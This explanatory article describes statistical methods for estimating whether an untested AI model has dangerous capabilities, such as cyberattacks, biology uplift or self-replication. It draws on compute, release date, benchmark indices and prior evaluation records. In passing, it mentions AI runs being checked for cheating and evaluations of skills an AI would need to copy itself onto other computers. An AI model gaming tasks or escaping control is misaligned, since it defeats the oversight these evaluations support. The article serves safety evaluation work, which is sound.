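# Estimating the Probability that an AI Model Is Dangerous from Its Training Compute, Release Date and Benchmark Scores

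## Judging an untested AI model from the record of tested ones

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as developing working cyberattacks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A danger evaluation is one or more tests meant to show whether a model has such a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tests "harmful capability evaluations". They include automatically graded question sets, hacking exercises, simulated attacks on a company network, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. With enough results on record, a statistician can estimate the chance that a new model has a given capability before anyone tests it for that capability. The estimate uses properties of the model that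 are easier to learn, mainly its training compute, release date and scores on general benchmarks.

A developer a few weeks from finishing a new model will need a while to test it thoroughly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, makes about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task, and then checks them for cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this typically takes at least one to two weeks. Outside evaluators do not always get that long. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro,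 Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

Evaluators have already tested dozens of earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) alone had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. What can the developer infer from such results about a model that nobody has tested?

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI already calls for roughly this kind of estimate. Developers who sign it define risk tiers for their most capable models and commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They must justify the estimate, which they may give as a probability distribution. They also commit to running lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, which they may define by the amount of training compute, and to widening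 the assessment if the results warrant it.

### Why a single base rate answers badly

The obvious first estimate is the base rate, which is the share of a stated group of models that have the capability. In an invented record of 60 tested models, six could develop a working cyberattack without human help, so the base rate is 10%. That figure is right as an average over the 60 models, but the developer is asking about a particular model. For a small model from several years ago, 10% is far too high. For the next frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability reached at its release), it is probably much too low.

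A pooled rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the new model. If evaluators tested another 30 small models and found the capability in none of them, the base rate would drop from 10% to 6.7%, but the developer would have no reason to think the new model is any safer.

Actual test results have changed too quickly to pool across years. Between 2023 and 2025, success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations, which test skills a system would need to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. The average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. These are success rates on tasks rather than shares of models, so they are not strictly base rates. Still, an average over the whole period would not accurately describe either the earliest or the latest models.

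One remedy is to narrow the group, for example to models released in the past six months. The narrower group resembles the new model more closely but contains fewer results. In a group of five models, each result shifts the rate by 20 percentage points. No suitable group exists for a model larger or more capable than any tested so far. Regression uses all 60 results and lets the probability vary smoothly with what is known about each model.

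### What the developer knows, and when

A covariate is a known property of a model that helps predict the outcome. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is available first because the developer plans it before training starts. The release date is only roughly planned at that stage and isn't certain until release. Benchmark scores require a trained model, though general benchmarks are usually much cheaper to run than danger evaluations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks compute, benchmarks and danger evaluations in order of increasing fidelity and cost. It recommends using compute to set the minimum strictness with which a model is treated, never the maximum, because the relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient.

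A developer can make a first estimate from a model's planned training compute and expected release date, then revise it once benchmark scores come in. Outsiders often don't know the training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release date alone as the starting point for its forecasts because developers no longer published the training compute of most frontier models.

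Release date helps predict how capable a model is, though it does not itself make a model capable. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it stands in for better algorithms and larger training runs, which have arrived together over the years. Release date therefore overlaps with the other predictors, so a model's recency, size and high scores are not three independent pieces of evidence. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' benchmark scores. Adding compute to the date contributed little, probably because later models are also larger.

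Benchmark scores need preparation before they can serve as a covariate, because different models took different tests and older tests have become too easy to separate the newer models. A capability index addresses both problems by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of the same tests, so two models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

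### From a score to a probability

A straight line makes a poor model of a probability, because if it slopes at all it eventually runs below zero or above one. The usual solution is to fit the straight line to the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 10% the logit is about −2.2, and at 90% it is about +2.2. The logit can be any number, so a straight line on this scale always converts to probabilities between 0% and 100%. Plotted as probabilities, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

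Suppose now that the 60 models in the invented record fall into three groups of 20, with ECI scores of 120, 135 and 150. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such a curve to yes-or-no results, gives the probabilities in the last column.

| ECI score | Models tested | Models with the capability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 135 | 20 | 1 | 4% |
| 150 | 20 | 5 | 26% |

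The fitted line is logit(p) = −1.07 + 0.14 × (ECI − 150). Ten more points of ECI add 1.4 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by about four from any starting score. The change in probability depends heavily on the starting score. Going from 120 to 130 raises the probability from 0.5% to 2%, while going from 150 to 160 raises it from 26% to 58%.

If the developer's new model scores 160, the estimate is 58%, compared with the base rate of 10%. This estimate is very uncertain because only six of the 60 models had the capability, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 91%. Even that interval is valid only if the line stays straight beyond 150, where the invented record has no models.

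Real benchmark scores follow curves of the same shape, but these curves show the share of problems a model solves, not the chance that it has a capability. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19%. The score more than doubled over 3.2 points of ECI, and its logit rose by about 1.

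The time horizon, a measure often used in work on cyber capability, is based on the same curve. METR records how long human experts take to complete each task, then fits a curve for the probability that a model succeeds as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run unattended. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third.

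A model's measured horizon also depends on the test conditions. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks similar to those in the institute's own collection, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. A larger budget would let models do more, especially the newest ones.

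### The typical model, the best model and the next frontier model

People who ask how dangerous "a model like this" would be may be asking quite different questions, and the answers can differ widely. In the invented record, 15 of the 20 models with an ECI of 150 lack the capability, so a typical one lacks it, but the best one has it. We can't tell from either fact what will come out next year.

An ordinary regression estimates what share of models with a given training compute, release date and set of benchmark scores will have the capability. A developer with a nearly finished model starts from this estimate, because it knows these covariates or soon will. Partial pooling can then raise or lower the estimate using results from the developer's earlier models.

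A regulator deciding whether models below some level of compute can safely go untested should consider the most capable of them, because one dangerous model is enough to cause harm and an average would hide it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used general benchmarks to estimate the score that 98% of finished models would not exceed, given the compute used to train their base model. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Models with the same compute score very differently, largely because developers refine them in different ways after the main training run, so a curve fitted to average scores would have been much lower.

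Forecasting the next frontier model is harder because outsiders don't know how much compute it will use, and nobody yet knows its benchmark scores. Forecasters therefore tend to track the trend among the best models over time. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first stage of their forecast only to models that were the best so far when released, and AISI does the same with its cyber time horizons. Such a trend can rise steeply while the typical new model, often a small and cheap one, stays far behind. It would therefore overstate the danger of a mid-sized model released in the same month as a frontier model.

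### Where the methods come from

The oldest part of this method is the compute scaling law. Within a model family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained by much the same recipe, prediction error falls along a regular curve as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied the idea to benchmark scores with S-shaped curves, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. When predicting across a tenfold increase in compute, the curves missed overall scores by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on individual tasks were much less regular. This matters for estimating danger because a dangerous capability is often more like an individual task than an average over many.

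However, different model families get different amounts of ability from the same compute, so a scaling law fitted to one family does not carry over to another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by using public benchmark results to place models from many families on common scales of capability, then predicting harder abilities from those scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index behind the ECI, which fits 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about compute or release date.

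Work on danger itself came mostly in 2025 and 2026. It includes AISI's trends and the Cyber ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI's trends and the Cyber ECI track how far a capability has advanced, but they do not estimate the probability that a particular untested model has it.

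Vaccaro and colleagues come closer to answering the developer's question by proposing a regression that predicts how much a new model would increase a person's ability to do harm. They would fit it to older models, with benchmark scores as the covariates and the results of past human trials as the outcome. New trials would then be used for spot checks and to follow up any prediction that crossed a preset threshold. The regression omits compute and release date, and it predicts an amount of uplift, whereas the developer wants the probability that the model has a given capability. Estimating that probability from compute, release date and benchmark scores requires combining parts that researchers have mostly built for other purposes.

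## How the hierarchical model works

An ordinary logistic regression gives the same probability to every model with the same training compute, release date and benchmark scores. Such models still differ in what they can do, and models from one family tend to differ from the rest in the same direction. A hierarchical regression therefore includes a term for the individual model and a term for its family, and the data are used to estimate how large these differences usually are. An analyst can then combine a model's own test results with those of other models in its family and of every other tested model.

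The full equation below is assembled from published parts. The studies in this section each fitted some of those parts, mostly to general benchmarks.

### The equation, level by level

Suppose model m attempts n_m tasks in a danger evaluation and passes y_m of them. The first level covers luck in testing:

y_m ~ Binomial(n_m, p_m)

The sign ~ means "follows this distribution", and p_m is the model's underlying success rate, the share it would pass of a very large number of similar tasks. On a set of ten tasks, a model with a 40% success rate passes four on average, but about one time in six it passes two or fewer.

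The invented record of 60 models held a yes or no for each model. A success rate carries more information, and a threshold turns it back into a yes or no. If an evaluator calls a model dangerous when it would pass at least half of such tasks, the probability of danger is the probability that p_m is 50% or more. (Where to put the threshold, and what to do about errors in the outcome itself, are matters for the next section.)

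The second level relates the success rate to what the analyst knows about the model:

logit(p_m) = a + b1·C_m + b2·D_m + b3·E_m + u_f + v_m

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_m | Training compute on a base-10 logarithmic scale |
| D_m | Release date, in years |
| E_m | Capability index, such as the ECI |
| a | The logit for a typical model, if the analyst measures each covariate from its average |
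| b1, b2, b3 | The change in the logit for ten times the compute, one more year, or one more index point, with the other two covariates held fixed |
| u_f | Family effect: how far family f as a whole sits above or below the regression line |
| v_m | Model effect: how far model m sits above or below the rest of its family |

The third level says how large the two kinds of effect tend to be:

u_f ~ Normal(0, τ_family²)
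v_m ~ Normal(0, τ_model²)

Both effects average zero, and the analyst estimates their spreads from the data. The between-model spread τ combines these two spreads, with τ² = τ_family² + τ_model². It describes how much two models from different families can differ even when their covariates are identical.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a sense of realistic effect sizes. They fitted a similar equation to 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The covariates were training compute, three release periods and the developer. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the logit. With compute and release period held fixed, Microsoft's models scored about 1.1 logits higher than DeepSeek's. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency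 were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That is a gap of 1.3 logits (0.79 × log₁₀ 41), which corresponds to a τ_model of about 0.5 if the effects are normal. A shift of 0.5 raises a success rate from 50% to 62%. The spread could well be larger for a dangerous capability, since MMLU-Pro is a general benchmark, though adding a capability index as a covariate would probably reduce it.

The family effect uses results from a developer's earlier models to adjust the prediction for a new one. Suppose τ_family is 0.4 and τ_model is 0.45, so that τ is about 0.6. The regression predicts a success rate of 62% for a new model from the covariates alone. Three earlier members of its family each took a ten-task test, and on average they scored one logit below their own predictions. Small tests are noisy, and part of each model's deviation is specific to that model, so the estimated family effect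 is only about −0.4 logits. This lowers the prediction for the new model from 62% to 52%.

All families share the same slopes in this equation. An analyst could fit separate slopes for each family, but few families have enough models. *Sloth* (2024), quoting earlier work, notes that researchers often have only three to five models per family. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws used separate slopes for each pair of family and benchmark. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor fit and weak predictions to that choice.

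### Several kinds of danger at once

Evaluators test for more than one dangerous capability, and the record for some of them is thin. One option is a separate regression for cyberattacks, biology and self-replication, which leaves the biology regression with very little data. Another is a single regression for all three, which assumes that ten more points of ECI matter equally in each. The hierarchical compromise gives each domain d its own intercept and slopes, and draws the slopes from a shared distribution. For the slope on the capability index:

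b3_d ~ Normal(B3, ω²)

B3 is the average slope over all domains, and ω is how much the slope differs between domains. If ω is zero, every domain has the same slope. If ω is very large, the analyst can learn nothing about one domain from the others.

In an invented example, the biology tests alone give a slope of 0.02 per ECI point, with a standard error of 0.06, so they barely constrain the slope. The average slope across domains is 0.12, and ω is 0.03. The combined estimate for biology is 0.10, close to the average because the biology data are weak. If the relation in biology is actually flat, this estimate will be too high until more biology results come in.

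*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on five laboratory-related tasks. The researchers fitted one version of their statistical model with unrelated effects for each task and another with partial pooling across tasks. They chose the pooled version using cross-validation, which checks predictions against data left out of the fit. The study estimates the effects of AI help on people, and it pools over tasks instead of AI models.

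Family effects can also be correlated across domains. Cai and colleagues gave each family a separate effect for each of four skills, and found that the effect for logical reasoning had correlations above 0.5 with the effects for mathematics and common sense. If danger domains behave similarly, a family's estimate for self-replication should rise when it scores higher than predicted on cyber tasks.

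### What has to be true of the models

Partial pooling assumes conditional exchangeability, which means that, given the models' covariates and families, the joint probability distribution of the model effects stays the same if the analyst swaps the models' labels. Once the analyst has accounted for compute, release date, index score and family, they know nothing else that would lead them to expect one model to exceed its prediction by more than another.

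The two models may differ a great deal, and the model effects allow for that. The assumption is about what the analyst knows, so it fails as soon as the analyst learns something relevant that the equation leaves out.

The same assumption must also hold for families, because predicting for a new developer's first model means treating its family as another draw from the same distribution as the existing families. The existing families are not a random sample from a larger population, so Cai and colleagues call their families "a working grouping" and use the distribution as a modelling device.

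A few awkward cases show how easily the assumption breaks.

A model trained mainly on biology data may have the same compute, date and ECI as a general-purpose model, but we would expect it to be better at biology. The two are therefore not exchangeable for biology, though they might still be for some unrelated capability. The analyst can add another covariate, such as the share of biology in the training data. But if the record contains only one or two such models, there is too little data to estimate its slope well, and the analyst has to supply a prior judgement or test the model directly. Mertens and colleagues found signs of specialisation in mathematics. The gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

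Training compute can understate the ability of a distilled model, a small "student" trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In a regression on compute and date with a slope of 0.79, a student trained with a hundredth of the teacher's compute gets a prediction 1.6 logits lower. If the teacher's prediction is 62%, the student's is 25%, even if the student has kept most of the teacher's ability. A capability index would capture some of that ability, but the compute term would still lower the prediction. The analyst should at least label distilled models and tie each student's effect to its teacher's.

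Ten fine-tunes of one base model, meaning versions adapted from it by further training, may be perfectly exchangeable with one another. They are still not ten independent pieces of evidence, because they share whatever is unusual about the base model. With the spreads used above and ten-task tests, ten models with a common family effect provide about as much information about the general relation as four unrelated models would. Testing more fine-tunes never raises that equivalent above about five. Fine-tunes of a single base model probably share more than ordinary family members do, which would make the true figures lower still. A regression that treats the ten as independent will have intervals that are much too narrow.

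Cai and colleagues had this problem with 285 models and took the opposite approach. They put fine-tuned models in separate families from their base models because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict, which gave them 170 families. Their equation therefore treats Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as unrelated apart from their size and training data. This avoids assuming that fine-tuning changes little, but it overstates the amount of independent evidence in the record. Adding a level for the base model, between family and model, would avoid both errors.

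### Weighing a test result against the prediction

A developer who has run a small danger evaluation has two estimates of the same quantity, one from the test and one from the regression. Write θ for the logit of the model's true success rate, z for the logit of its observed rate, and μ for the regression's prediction, including any estimated family effect. Approximately,

z ~ Normal(θ, s²) and θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

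where s² is the sampling variance, the variance that comes from using a limited number of tasks. It is roughly 1 divided by the number of passes, plus 1 divided by the number of failures.

The most probable θ makes the sum (z − θ)²/s² + (θ − μ)²/τ² as small as possible. At the minimum the slope of this sum is zero, so

(z − θ)/s² = (θ − μ)/τ²

Solving for θ gives the shrinkage formula:

estimate = w·z + (1 − w)·μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

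The estimate is a weighted mean of the model's own result and the prediction. A longer test reduces s² and moves weight to the model's own result. A smaller τ means that models tend to fall closer to their predictions, so the prediction gets more weight. For an untested model, the estimate is μ, with a spread of τ around it. If evaluators have tested many models in the same family, the family effect is nearly known and the spread is closer to τ_model.

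Fay and Herriot introduced the linear version of this model in 1979 to estimate figures for small groups of people from census data. *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Ignatiadis and Wager, 2019) extended it to predictions from any method, including machine learning.

Suppose a model passes 3 of 10 tasks. Its observed logit is −0.85 and s² is 1/3 + 1/7, or 0.48. One analyst ignores the covariates and pulls the result towards the mean of all tested models, which is 12%. Another pulls it towards 62%, the regression's prediction for a model with these covariates. The second analyst's τ is smaller because the covariates account for much of the difference between models.

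| | Common mean | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the test | 12% (logit −1.99) | 62% (logit 0.49) |
| Between-model spread τ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight on the model's own result | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Estimated success rate | 26% (logit −1.05) | 48% (logit −0.09) |
| Chance that the true rate is above 50% | 5% | 42% |

The same test result lowers the estimate in one column and raises it in the other. Ignatiadis and Wager found the same effect in film ratings. They estimated the ratings given by a large group of viewers from those of a randomly chosen tenth, and examined 253 films tagged as both horror and science fiction. For films with few ratings, shrinking towards the average of all films mostly raised the estimate, while shrinking towards a regression that included genre lowered it, because such films tend to get low ratings. The regression-based version had the smallest error.

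### Why 3 out of 10 now looks worse, and when it shouldn't

A score of 3 out of 10 probably reflects some good luck if similar models typically pass 12% of tasks, and some bad luck if the regression predicts that the model should pass 62%. If the regression is right, a result of three or fewer comes up about one time in ten. The test partly reassured the second analyst, whose probability that the model's true pass rate was above 50% fell from 79% to 42%.

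A model may also score low because evaluators gave it too few tokens or poor tools. In that case, the regression gives them a useful reason to try harder before accepting the result.

But the higher figure can be wrong, because the calculation treats the 62% as known, while a real regression has to estimate it. In the invented record of 60 models, the prediction for a model with an ECI of 160 had a standard error of about 1 on the logit scale. Accounting for that uncertainty raises the weight on the model's own result from 0.43 to 0.74 and lowers the estimate from 48% to 38%. For a model more capable than any in the record, even this correction assumes that the regression line stays straight beyond the record.

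The analyst may also know why the score is low. If the developer removed most material on the dangerous subject from the training data, the AI model is no longer exchangeable with others of the same general ability, and pulling its score up towards theirs ignores the effect of that removal.

Shrinkage can err in the opposite direction, which is arguably worse for safety. Suppose the regression predicts 12%, τ is 0.6 and the model passes 7 of 10 tasks. The formula gives an estimated success rate of 32%. That may be sensible for further tasks of the same kind, but the model has already passed seven. If one of those seven is dangerous by itself, the evaluator shouldn't discount it because the regression predicted a low success rate.

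With a prediction of 62% and τ of 0.6, a model that fails all ten tasks still gets an estimate of about 33%, because the prediction pulls the estimate up so strongly. The simple formula doesn't work in this case because the logit of 0% is minus infinity, so statistical software uses the binomial distribution directly. I would want very strong evidence for the value of τ before acting on that estimate.

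The mathematical guarantees aren't enough for an evaluator, because they concern average error. Ignatiadis and Wager proved that, under fairly mild conditions, their method has a lower average error than the raw results even when the covariates are useless. They also tested it on crime rates in 2,118 American communities. With samples of 200 people from each community, its squared error was about a third lower than that of the raw rates, and with samples of 500 it was 15% lower. An evaluator cares most about the rare model that is far more dangerous than its covariates suggest, and shrinkage moves the estimate for that model furthest from the truth.

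### Estimating the spreads

The estimate for the model that passed 3 of 10 tasks depends heavily on τ. With the prediction fixed at 62%, it changes as follows:

| Between-model spread τ | Weight on own result | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 48% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 35% |

Analysts handle the unknown slopes and spreads in two main ways. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the data, then treats the estimates as exact. Full Bayes gives them prior distributions and averages the answer over the values that remain plausible given the data. With hundreds of families, the two approaches usually give similar answers because the data leave little doubt about the spreads.

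Ignatiadis and Wager use empirical Bayes. They fit the regression to one half of the data and estimate the spread from its errors on the other half, because its errors on the data it was fitted to would understate the spread. The estimated spread therefore also includes the regression's own inaccuracy. Cai and colleagues also estimate the general parameters first and then use them in the calculation for each family, but their prediction intervals allow for error in those parameters. Their theoretical results hold as the number of families grows, and their study had 170.

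Records of danger evaluations cover far fewer families, so a point estimate of the family spread can be badly wrong. A simple estimate takes the variance of the family averages and subtracts the part due to noise and to differences within families. If the true τ_family is 0.4 and there are five families with three tested models each, the subtracted part is at least as large as the variance about a third of the time, and the estimated spread is then zero. With 20 families, the estimate is zero about 8% of the time. An analyst who accepts an estimate of zero will ignore a developer's record. In the earlier example, the prediction for the new model would have stayed at 62% instead of falling to 52%.

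Full Bayes doesn't fix the spread between families at zero, but with few families the prior strongly influences the result. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed this using data on coaching for a school admissions test. With eight schools, a uniform prior on the spread between schools worked well. With only the first three, it left a long tail of implausibly large spreads, which would mean too little pooling. A prior that mildly penalized very large spreads removed most of the tail. Another popular prior, meant to be neutral, pushed the spread towards zero even with all eight schools.

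Gelman advised starting with the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, and expecting to need more groups when the regression also has slopes to estimate. The danger regression has at least three slopes. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman later preferred a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which on the logit scale puts half the probability on spreads below about 0.67. That seems a reasonable starting point for a handful of model families, provided the analyst also reports how the answer changes under other priors.

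### What evaluators have fitted so far

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for full Bayesian analysis of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on three problems. In the simplest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance fell midway between the two domains.

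They then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The results largely agreed with conventional tests, as expected with hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark. With so much data, their half-normal prior for the spread between models (τ), which had a scale of 0.1, did little harm. The prior could matter a great deal on a ten-task danger evaluation, where a τ of 0.1 would give a model's own result a weight of only 2%.

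The third problem is closer to a danger evaluation. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A binomial distribution with one success rate fits such results poorly. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

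*Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports the same problem on a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark. Allowing for the extra variation barely changed the ranking of the systems, but it showed that standard methods greatly understate the uncertainty. In the worked example, doubling s² to allow for this variation would cut the weight on the model's own result from 0.43 to 0.27 and raise the estimate from 48% to 53%.

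*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared hierarchical regression with three alternatives. Simple confidence intervals and resampling of individual questions both ignore how questions are grouped, and they gave biased estimates that could make models look different when they were not. Resampling whole groups gave estimates that changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, hierarchical regression was the most stable method, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling groups.

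HiBayES gives each model its own effect and uses task difficulty and the reasoning effort allowed as predictors. Neither study includes training compute, release date or a capability index in the regression. HiBayES can therefore estimate how well a tested model performs, and the uncertainty in that estimate, but it has no regression line for predicting how well an untested model would perform. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting an untested model's capabilities from those of another model in the same family as future work.

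Cai and colleagues supply what the other approach lacks. Their equation includes model size, the amount of training data and a family effect, and it produces prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated. It has no release date and no effect for the individual model, so if a model outperforms its family on every benchmark, the equation treats each result as a separate coincidence. It also predicts scores on general benchmarks rather than danger evaluations. To answer the developer's question, an analyst would have to combine the two approaches and fit the result to danger evaluations, which have far fewer tests and model families.

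## What is being predicted: defining and measuring a dangerous capability

A regression needs an outcome for every model in the dataset, but evaluators can't observe a dangerous capability directly. They rely on test results and on judgments based on those results. Both are incomplete measures, and errors in them can change the fitted slopes considerably.

### Four outcomes to choose from

The simplest outcome is a yes/no judgment that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, defines "High" capability in cybersecurity as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A yes/no judgment is closest to what the developer wants to know, but it puts a model that narrowly misses the threshold in the same category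 as one that can barely write code. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, similarly argues that tests that count only complete attacks hide progress on individual steps, and that a model can help a human attacker a great deal by speeding up the hardest steps.

A score on a danger benchmark keeps more of the detail but is less closely tied to harm. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), these exercises test isolated skills along pre-scripted attack paths and can't show whether a model could run a realistic campaign. Nobody knows how likely a model that scores 70% is to succeed in a real attack.

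Time horizons, which AISI uses for its cyber trends, differ greatly between domains. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a regression on the logarithm of the horizon treats both as the same tenfold gain.

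Uplift is the most direct measure of what a model adds to human misuse. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI. On the easiest attack, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. It took about four months and covered several models, so it would provide very little data for a regression that needs one outcome per model.

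### An ability crossing a cut-off

A yes/no outcome can be modelled as a continuous ability that crosses a cut-off. The ability is again θ, the logit of the model's true success rate, and the model counts as dangerous if θ is greater than a cut-off c. With θ normally distributed around the prediction μ with spread τ, as before,

P(dangerous) = Φ((μ − c)/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing the normal distribution with a logistic one gives ordinary logistic regression, and the two curves are almost the same shape.

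The earlier model, with a predicted success rate of 62% and a τ of 0.6, had a 79% chance of being dangerous when the cut-off was 50%. That chance rises to 99% with a cut-off of 30% and falls to 7% with a cut-off of 80%. An analyst who has the success rates can calculate all three, but one who has only yes/no labels has to accept the cut-off the evaluator chose.

The right cut-off depends on how the capability would be used. A 50% success rate may be sensible if an attacker gets one attempt, but it is far too high if the attacker can keep trying without consequences. OpenAI allows for this in its simulated network attacks by counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a scenario 56% of the time.

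Keeping only yes/no labels can also discard much of the information in the data. When 10% of models are labeled yes and the covariate has a weak effect, 60 labels give about as precise an estimate of the slope as 20 direct measurements of ability.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators did not draw it out. Drawing out an ability is called elicitation, and evaluators do it with prompts, tools, a larger token budget or fine-tuning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with better tools or more computing power may get further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

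Refusals cause the same problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking looked less knowledgeable than GPT-5.2-Codex on one biology test because it refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Codex. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the published scores don't include that adjustment.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the lower bound into a mathematical model. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and suppose that a model's true level is y_t. The tests have a sensitivity r(u) at each level u, so the chance of detecting the danger within a narrow band of width du is r(u)du. The evaluator's estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. It can be no higher than some level y only if every test between y and y_t misses,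 and multiplying the chances of all those misses gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate eventually averages about 1/k below the true value. The chance of failing to notice that the model has passed a threshold y* is exp(−k(y_t − y*)).

In their illustration, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results imply values of k of about 2 and 0.5. By the time a model reaches level 10, the chance that the crossing has been missed is just under 10% with the weaker tests and almost zero with the stronger ones. If nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, so that sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the chance of a miss rises to about 40% with the weaker tests and 10% with the stronger ones.

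The theory assumes that tests never give false alarms. Bova and colleagues also found it difficult to infer r(u) from real evaluations, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But if tests miss more as models become more capable, the record understates the capabilities of the strongest models most, and a regression fitted to it has too shallow a slope.

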